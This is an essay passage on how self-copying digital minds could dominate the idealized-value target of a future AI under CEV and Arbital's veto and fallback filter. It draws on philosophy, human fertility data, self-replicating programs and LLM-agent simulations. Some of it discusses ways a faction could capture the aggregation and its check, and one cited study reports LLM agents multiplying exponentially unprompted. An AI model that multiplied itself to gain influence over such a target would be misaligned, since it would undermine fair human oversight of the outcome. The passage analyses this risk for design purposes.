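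Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replies that an arbitrary desire can give someone a good reason. A preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla is arbitrary in Smith's sense, but it is a reason to choose chocolate. Sobel sees nothing confused in the idea that all our reasons are like this. On that view, Nadia does not need to explain her desires to anyone.

Sobel also points out that Smith counts people's desires as agreeing when each person would describe them the same way from their own point of view. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves agree in this sense. If every idealized mind wanted only copies of itself, they would all have converged in this sense too, but the AI would still have to decide whose copies to run.

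Sobel raises a further difficulty with a distinction between tastes and ideals, which he borrows from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he opposes it even in an imagined case where he wants to be cruel. Full convergence would require everyone to agree on which preferences are tastes and to share the same ideals, including personal ones about what kind of person to be. A mind with only a taste for being numerous would not mind losing that taste, but a mind that held it as an ideal would regard losing it as a kind of corruption. A faction that designed its own members would presumably give them the ideal rather than the taste.

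Smith now thinks his 1994 route leads to "a dead end" and argues instead from agency. People who reflect can come to know that they exist and are agents, and he thinks this is enough to subject them all to certain moral requirements on how they act. Even if he is right, those requirements might not affect the wish for copies. For example, a rule against taking other people's hardware would still let a faction fill its own with copies.

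Other writers doubt that even humans would converge. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in an essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, but if given unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it.

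Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot are still close together after ten meters, whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They might also reflect in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to their first intuitions. Forethought considers agreement more likely if there are objective moral truths, but warns that people might learn them and not care to act on them. Nadia, for example, could conclude that she ought to make room for others and still want the copies.

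None of this shows that replicator values in particular would survive. But the more people's values diverge under reflection, the more reflection may favor copies. Exact copies start with the same values, and if they reflect in the same way they reach the same conclusions, unless small differences in their experience lead them to different ones. Eight billion humans might end up with thousands of separate ideals, and a much smaller number of copies could then be the largest group that agrees on anything controversial.

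### Growing up together

CEV asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". The AI would model people's influence on one another, rather than the person you would become alone in a padded cell, and Yudkowsky hopes this will capture the social forces that make people nicer. He was writing about humans and does not discuss what follows if most of the minds in the imagined discussion are copies, but they might then shape the discussion as well as outnumber the other minds in the count.

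Suppose 10% of minds are original humans who want 10% of the land left wild, and 90% are copies who want 90% left wild. The average is 82%. During the discussion, everyone moves a quarter of the way toward that average. The humans now want 28% and the copies 88%, but the average is still 82%. If everyone is equally easy to persuade, discussion doesn't change the plain average.

If the AI models a discussion among all minds but then counts only the humans, the target rises from 10% to 28%, although no copy has a vote. Designers who close the extrapolation base would therefore also have to keep later copies out of the imagined discussion, or at least limit their influence there.

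The discussion also matters if the copies never change their minds. If it continues, the humans eventually want 90% of the land left wild, as the copies do. This happens sooner when the copies make up a larger share of the participants. If they are 90% of the participants, the humans move more than halfway in three rounds. If they are 1%, moving that far takes about 277 rounds.

Idealized people should be harder to sway by numbers alone. If they know that a million speakers are copies of one mind, they can treat the copies' agreement as one opinion. But people also pick up values from those they work with, live with and fall in love with, and the humans in this population would mostly meet copies. Yudkowsky allows that some social influences may not be worth modeling, and says the AI need not search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. The AI could also leave out the pressure of numbers.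 However, he expects the combined volition to judge which influences to leave out, so copies who already dominated it would help decide whether their own influence counted.

The discussion could also weaken the faction. A million copies of one person who talk mainly to each other are almost as isolated as someone in the padded cell, and meeting strangers might make them care less about how many of them there are. A designer who foresaw this would choose minds that are hard to persuade.

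### The contributors' check

If replicator values survive, someone could still inspect the result before the AI acts on it. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and could only approve or stop it. He thought this was dangerous because an American from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000. A judge shown a world full of copies of one person might recoil for good reasons or only because the world was unfamiliar. Yudkowsky was also wary of adding filters to CEV, since they might contain errors or rule out something that made more sense than it seemed to.

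Arbital later added a filter anyway, as part of the contributors' veto described earlier. To keep strategy out of the veto, the AI deletes any worry about being vetoed when it idealizes everyone, so that the worry cannot influence the result. It also removes any thought the contributors have, while judging that result, about whether the fallback would suit them better.

The filter applies only after a first veto, when the AI computes what Arbital calls the Fallback-CEV. The filter discards any decision process that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's idealized wishes nor care about their welfare. Arbital describes this as a kind of poetic justice, because someone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when the designers exclude the part of them that would do so.

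Arbital does not apply this filter to copying, but the effects are fairly easy to work out. A faction that would fill every computer with its own copies and let everyone else lose their hardware would be removed, however large it was, because exact copies would all fail the test. A faction that enjoyed being numerous, but would ask others what they wanted and leave them room, would keep the full weight of every copy. The result for a faction that multiplies to restore wetlands would depend on how it would treat the people who live beside the wetlands. If the test is taken literally, a faction that cared about others' welfare but never asked their opinion would also pass.

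Suppose there are 8 billion humans, 32 billion indifferent copies and 40 billion benevolent ones. The humans have 10% of the weight and the benevolent copies have 50%. Once the filter removes the indifferent copies, the humans have about 17% and the benevolent copies 83%, so most of the indifferent copies' weight goes to the other copying faction. If the filter also removed nine in ten humans, a concern raised on Arbital, the remaining humans would have about 2%.

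If the benevolent copies had dominated from the start, the contributors would probably have approved the first result, and the AI would never have reached the fallback.

Copying could also affect the check. Arbital would weight the contributors by a mix of how much they did, how much others could reasonably have expected of them, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. If a programmer and her 999 copies did 90% of the work on the AI, weighting by work done would give them 90% of the influence over the check. Weighting by effort relative to ability would give each copy who did all she could as much influence as a human who did the same. The designers would have to make copies share one vote here too, or a single lineage could approve the target that its own copying had produced.

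## What existing populations show about selection on values

No population of digital minds has voted, so the evidence has to come from populations that resemble one in some respect. Human families provide evidence about whether groups multiply at different rates and pass on their values. Self-copying software provides evidence about the same two premises when inheritance is nearly exact. Fake accounts provide evidence only about whether greater numbers bring more weight.

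### Large families that run in families

Hanson and Bostrom expect selection to eventually reverse the fall in human birth rates. This requires people from large families to have more children themselves, which they do, but the link is weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each additional sibling is associated with about 4% higher fertility. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews studies of twins, adoptees and families, and concludes that genes explain roughly 20% to 40% of the variation in how many children people have in modern populations. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a lower figure of about 15%.

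People probably inherit an orientation toward having children rather than the ability to conceive. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that researchers more often point to this orientation, which is about as close as humans come to inheriting replicator values.

Even weak inheritance can raise fertility. If half of all couples have one child and half have three, the average couple has two. But three-quarters of the children grow up in the larger families, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. If heritability is 30%, the next generation will have 2.15 children per couple. Collins and Page add this effect to the United Nations' population model, which otherwise assumes that fertility in rich countries fluctuates around a fixed long-term level. This raises projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and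 the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

Their model assumes that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which the average child's family is always exactly one child larger than the average family. In the model, once a country has completed its transition to low fertility, births therefore tend to rise by about 0.3 per woman each generation, regardless of how people's preferences change. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* objects that the opposite happened in developed countries over the previous half century.

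That reply also shows fertility falling among the groups that selection should favor. Fertility fell in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. Religious women in the United States have more children than nonreligious women, but completed fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and the 1970s. Some countries' populations are now shrinking. *Replacement Fertility* (2024) reports that Japan's fertility fell below replacement in 1974 and its population began to decline in 2012, while China's population peaked in 2022.

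This is good evidence against runaway human growth, but an AI that averages wishes responds to each group's share of the population, not to the population's size. In the reply's own example, women of a high-fertility type average 1.2 daughters, and 80% of those daughters keep the type. Women of a low-fertility type average 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility type. The population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, yet the high-fertility type ends up as about three-quarters of it.

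### Which opinions large families spread

*Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (Vogl and Freese, 2020) provides the most direct measurement of selection on political values. It uses survey answers from about 12,000 American adults between 2004 and 2018 to compare actual opinion with what it would have been if every family had counted equally, however many siblings it had. Actual opposition to same-sex marriage was 41%, compared with 38% under equal weighting, and opposition to abortion was 57%, compared with 53%. These gaps are close to what the covariance term of the Price equation measures for one generation.

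Over the same 14 years, opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% to 25%. It fell by similar amounts in small and large families, so growing up with many conservative siblings did not prevent people from changing their views. Selection had raised opposition by about three points, while people changing their minds had lowered it by more than thirty. As opposition became less common, selection accounted for a larger proportion of it than in 2004, reaching 7.9 million of the 54.8 million remaining opponents by 2018.

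Selection did not favor American conservatism as a whole. Conservative views on government spending, immigration and guns had weak or negative links to family size, and Republicans did not have more children than other people. Religion and education explain most of the pattern that Vogl and Freese found, and both are linked much more closely to views about the family than to those about taxes.

Copying would probably be less selective, because an exact copy keeps all of the original's opinions. If a devout emulation multiplied because her faith encouraged it, her taste in architecture and her opinion of zoos would gain weight in the AI's target too.

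### A growing religious minority in Israel

Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews (Haredim) are a better human comparison for a fast-copying faction because they have large families, separate schools and their own political parties. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky 2026) counts 1.31 million Haredim, or 12.9% of Israelis. Haredi women have 6.2 children on average, compared with 2.6 for Arab women and 2.3 for other Jewish women. After subtracting people who leave, the Haredi population grows by 3.45% a year, about twice as fast as the rest of the country. At these rates, the ratio of Haredim to other Israelis would double in roughly 40 years, compared with one month for the data-center faction in the earlier example.

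Forecasts differ even for this well-studied group. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Haredim in Israel 2050* projects that Haredim will make up about 22% of the population by 2050, and cites an official projection of 24.4% from the Central Bureau of Statistics. For 2065, the official medium projection is 32%, but Regev and Miletzky expect only 22% or 23% at current fertility, and 18% if fertility averages five children. Part of the disagreement is about current fertility. Regev and Miletzky report that Haredi fertility has been declining since 2004, while The Jerusalem Post reports an Israel Democracy Institute estimate of about 6.5 children, largely unchanged over the past decade.

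JTA's *Israel's demographic future* (2017) reported an earlier official revision that raised the long-range forecast of the Haredi population from 4.5 million to 5.25 million. The forecast Haredi share stayed at 29% because the forecast for the whole country also rose, from 15.5 million to 18 million.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* reports that 13.3% of adults aged 20 to 64 who were raised as Haredim have left the group. It finds that movement in and out lowers the projected Haredi population for 2067 by 14%, from 6.78 million to 5.86 million. Leaving doesn't always mean rejecting the group's values, since 64% of those who left still call themselves religious or very religious.

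The rate also varies between Haredi communities, and this strengthens selection because the group with more children also keeps more of them. Hasidic women have seven children on average, and 5.4% of people raised Hasidic leave. Sephardi Haredi women have 5.3 children, and 26.4% leave. If those rates held for today's children, a Hasidic mother would have 6.6 children who stay and a Sephardi mother 3.9. The Hasidic advantage is about 32% from fertility alone and 70% with retention included. A faction of uploads might likewise gain more by making its copies loyal than by making them slightly faster.

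The Haredim also provide some evidence about the third premise, because they vote as a bloc to an unusual degree. In 2022, 86% of people who called themselves Haredi voted for one of two Haredi parties, United Torah Judaism or Shas, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Voting Patterns of Jews in the 2022 Elections by Religious Self-Definition*. The institute's *What Motivates Haredi Voters?* explains how the parties achieve this. Rabbis rule that voting for them is a religious duty, and on election day activists check computerized lists and call or visit anyone who hasn't voted.

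Even so, the Haredi parties' power has not grown steadily with the Haredi population. INSS's *The Israeli Electorate from the Perspective of the 2022 Elections* (2022) finds that these parties' share of the vote rose from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.2% in 2022, but that they had held between 16 and 18 of the 120 seats in parliament since 2003. INSS attributes the flat seat count to Haredim who vote for other parties. Population growth also takes time to affect elections, because 56% of Haredim are under 19 and most of them cannot vote yet.

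In the election of October 27, 2026, Shas fell from 11 seats to six. *Israeli ultra-Orthodox party thuds from kingmakers to election losers* (Al-Monitor, 2026) attributes the loss mainly to working-class Sephardic Jews outside the Haredi core, who were unhappy with the party's alliance with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A party that grows through persuasion can lose votes the same way. *How Netanyahu's bloc gained 83,000 votes but lost 11 Knesset seats* (Drukman, 2026) reports that Netanyahu's whole bloc won more votes than in 2022 but a smaller share, because turnout grew faster.

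The effect of Haredi growth on policy is hard to isolate. The best-known Haredi demand is that men who study religion full-time be exempt from army service. Israel first granted that exemption in 1948, when it covered about 400 students, so Haredi growth cannot explain how it began. In 2024, when the Haredi share of the population was far larger, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for continuing the exemption, and the Haredi parties went into the 2026 election without having passed a law to restore it.

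The growth of the Haredi population may even have made the exemption harder to defend, because the burden on everyone else increases with the number of people exempted. Haredim now make up 23.5% of the Israelis due for military service each year, and the Israel Democracy Institute expects that share to reach 40% by 2050. The non-Haredi majority has noticed this drift and still has the votes to respond.

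A small party can also get more than its share of influence when nobody can govern without it. After the 2026 election, Ynet's *Netanyahu ally offers Eisenkot path to PM, demands Haredi draft exemption* (2026) reported that United Torah Judaism planned to offer to back the opposition leader, Gadi Eisenkot, for prime minister if he supported a law exempting Haredim from the draft. An AI that took a plain average would give no faction this bargaining power, so Israeli coalition politics is a poor guide to how much influence a given share of minds would have.

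### Programs that copy themselves

Software is copied more faithfully than human traits are inherited. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that copied itself, and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra, where its descendants competed for processor time and memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that mutation produced a variety of programs, including parasites. Ray's original program had 80 instructions. One parasite had only 45, because it had lost its own copying routine and used its neighbors'. Selection favored small programs because they copied faster, although nobody had asked for them. A similar pressure would push a faction toward minds that need as few resources as possible while still qualifying for a vote.

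In Tierra, a person wrote the first self-copying program. *Computational Life* (2024) instead fills several simple computing environments with random programs that can modify one another, and rewards nothing. Self-copying programs still tend to appear, even when the experimenters add no background mutation. This suggests that screening a population's first members may not keep fast copiers out, although a mind would be much harder to rearrange into a copier than random code is.

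Avida, a successor to Tierra, gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations, so the experimenter decides part of what selection rewards. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) also rewards computation. Random programs occupy a grid divided into niches, each with its own polynomial to compute. A program that computes it correctly interacts with others more often, but the system supplies no way to copy programs, so self-replication has to evolve.

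Over a million rounds, copying and problem-solving consistently emerged together. A program that solved its polynomial but could not copy itself was eventually overwritten by one that could. Among the programs that copied themselves, those that also solved their polynomials spread further. The wetland faction from the discussion of instrumental copying is in the same position as the solver.

These experiments support the first premise and the inheritance part of the second, but only for behavior. The programs inherit instructions but do not represent goals, so the experiments cannot show whether a goal would survive reflection. A parasite in Tierra, for example, has no representation of how the simulated computer should be run.

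### Language models with inherited instructions

Agents built on language models come closer, because their inherited instructions can describe aims in ordinary words. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 agents answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. When an agent is removed, its replacement gets a mutated copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Under one payment rule, an agent earns 100 units for any answer but pays a fine of 500 if the answer is wrong, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. Another rule has no fine, so a careless guess earns as much as a correct answer.

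The experiment includes a control that removes agents and picks parents at random. Repeatedly rewriting a prompt may change it in a consistent direction even without selection, and the control measures how much. A faction that rewrote its copies' instructions every generation would need a similar check to know why the copies' aims had shifted. But a prompt is a small part of what determines an agent's behavior. All 20 agents share one underlying model, so the values it acquired in training cannot vary between them, and selection cannot act on those values.

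*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) gives its agents explicit moral outlooks and follows their lineages through a simulated world of hunter-gatherers. One type, which has almost pure replicator values, is instructed to live as long as possible and have as many children as it can, but to spend no effort on raising them. Where children depend on their parents for food, such an agent may leave fewer descendants than one that loves its family. A copied adult needs no raising, so selection among uploads would not disfavor this neglect.

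Agents can reproduce without being instructed to. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents with no stated survival goal multiplied exponentially over 200 steps in a simulated landscape with plenty of resources. Most reproduced as soon as they had close to the minimum energy required, while others built up larger reserves first. All began with identical prompts, so different instructions did not cause these habits, and no lineage had a distinctive aim to pass on. The agents may also have been acting out a familiar kind of game, since their training data probably included many descriptions of simulated creatures. The experimenters used only one inexpensive model for this part of the study because unrestricted growth made computing prohibitively expensive, which lends a little support to Hanson's view that money would limit copying.

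Values can also spread without any new agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users, each of whom chooses an AI model and a general attitude for an assistant to follow. A user compares results with a random peer and sometimes adopts the peer's choices. If the peer did better by one unit, the chance of copying is about 73%. Occasional random changes keep the population from settling on a single choice. If an AI counted these users toward its target values, the target would change because users imitated successful peers, even though the membership stayed the same. Opposition to same-sex marriage also fell because existing people changed their views, and this happened much faster than selection through births.

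### Comments from people who never wrote them

The third premise is easiest to study where identities are very easy to create. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic. It received more than 22 million. In a 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

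Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments against net neutrality, mostly by using real people's names without their consent. The comments cost $4.2 million to generate, or about 50 cents each. About 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality. One college student submitted more than 7.7 million of these, using software and invented names.

The two sides came close to canceling each other out, much as the strategy-stealing argument would predict. But people who wrote their own comments went from making up the whole public record to less than a fifth of it, because they were the only group that did not multiply.

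The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 and said it had considered the substance of the comments, not their number. That was the most effective defense available, since repeating an argument a million times doesn't make it any better. In 2021, three companies that had supplied fake comments agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties. The attorney general recommended technical barriers to automated submissions and stronger laws against impersonation. An AI with an idealized-value target could judge factual arguments on their merits, as the FCC said it had. But it would still need some way to weigh people's conflicting wishes, which can't be judged on their merits separately from the minds that hold them.

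Organizers who have to count votes usually try to find the false ones. In 2015, Major League Baseball let fans choose the starting players for its All-Star Game online, with up to 35 votes for each email address. By June, Kansas City Royals players led at eight of the nine American League positions. The league said it had canceled more than 60 million of over 300 million votes because it suspected they were improper. Four Royals won. The cancellations may have affected the result, but fans of other teams had also begun voting in greater numbers, so the result does not show how well the league's screening worked.

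This kind of screening looks for signs that accounts don't belong to separate people, such as thousands of similar addresses registered together. Digital minds could pass any such test honestly. Vera's 900 copies, for example, really exist and want the island to be forest, and unlike invented fans, they may have claims of their own.

Researchers could build a closer test with existing tools. They could give groups of language-model agents different political aims and equal budgets, and let each group spend on its cause or on creating more agents. All the groups would know that a final average of every agent's wishes would decide the outcome. Their spending would show whether groups with some aims make more copies than others. If the agents then held long discussions before the final average was taken, researchers could see whether the copies kept their makers' aims. No result would settle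 whether the agents deserved to be counted.
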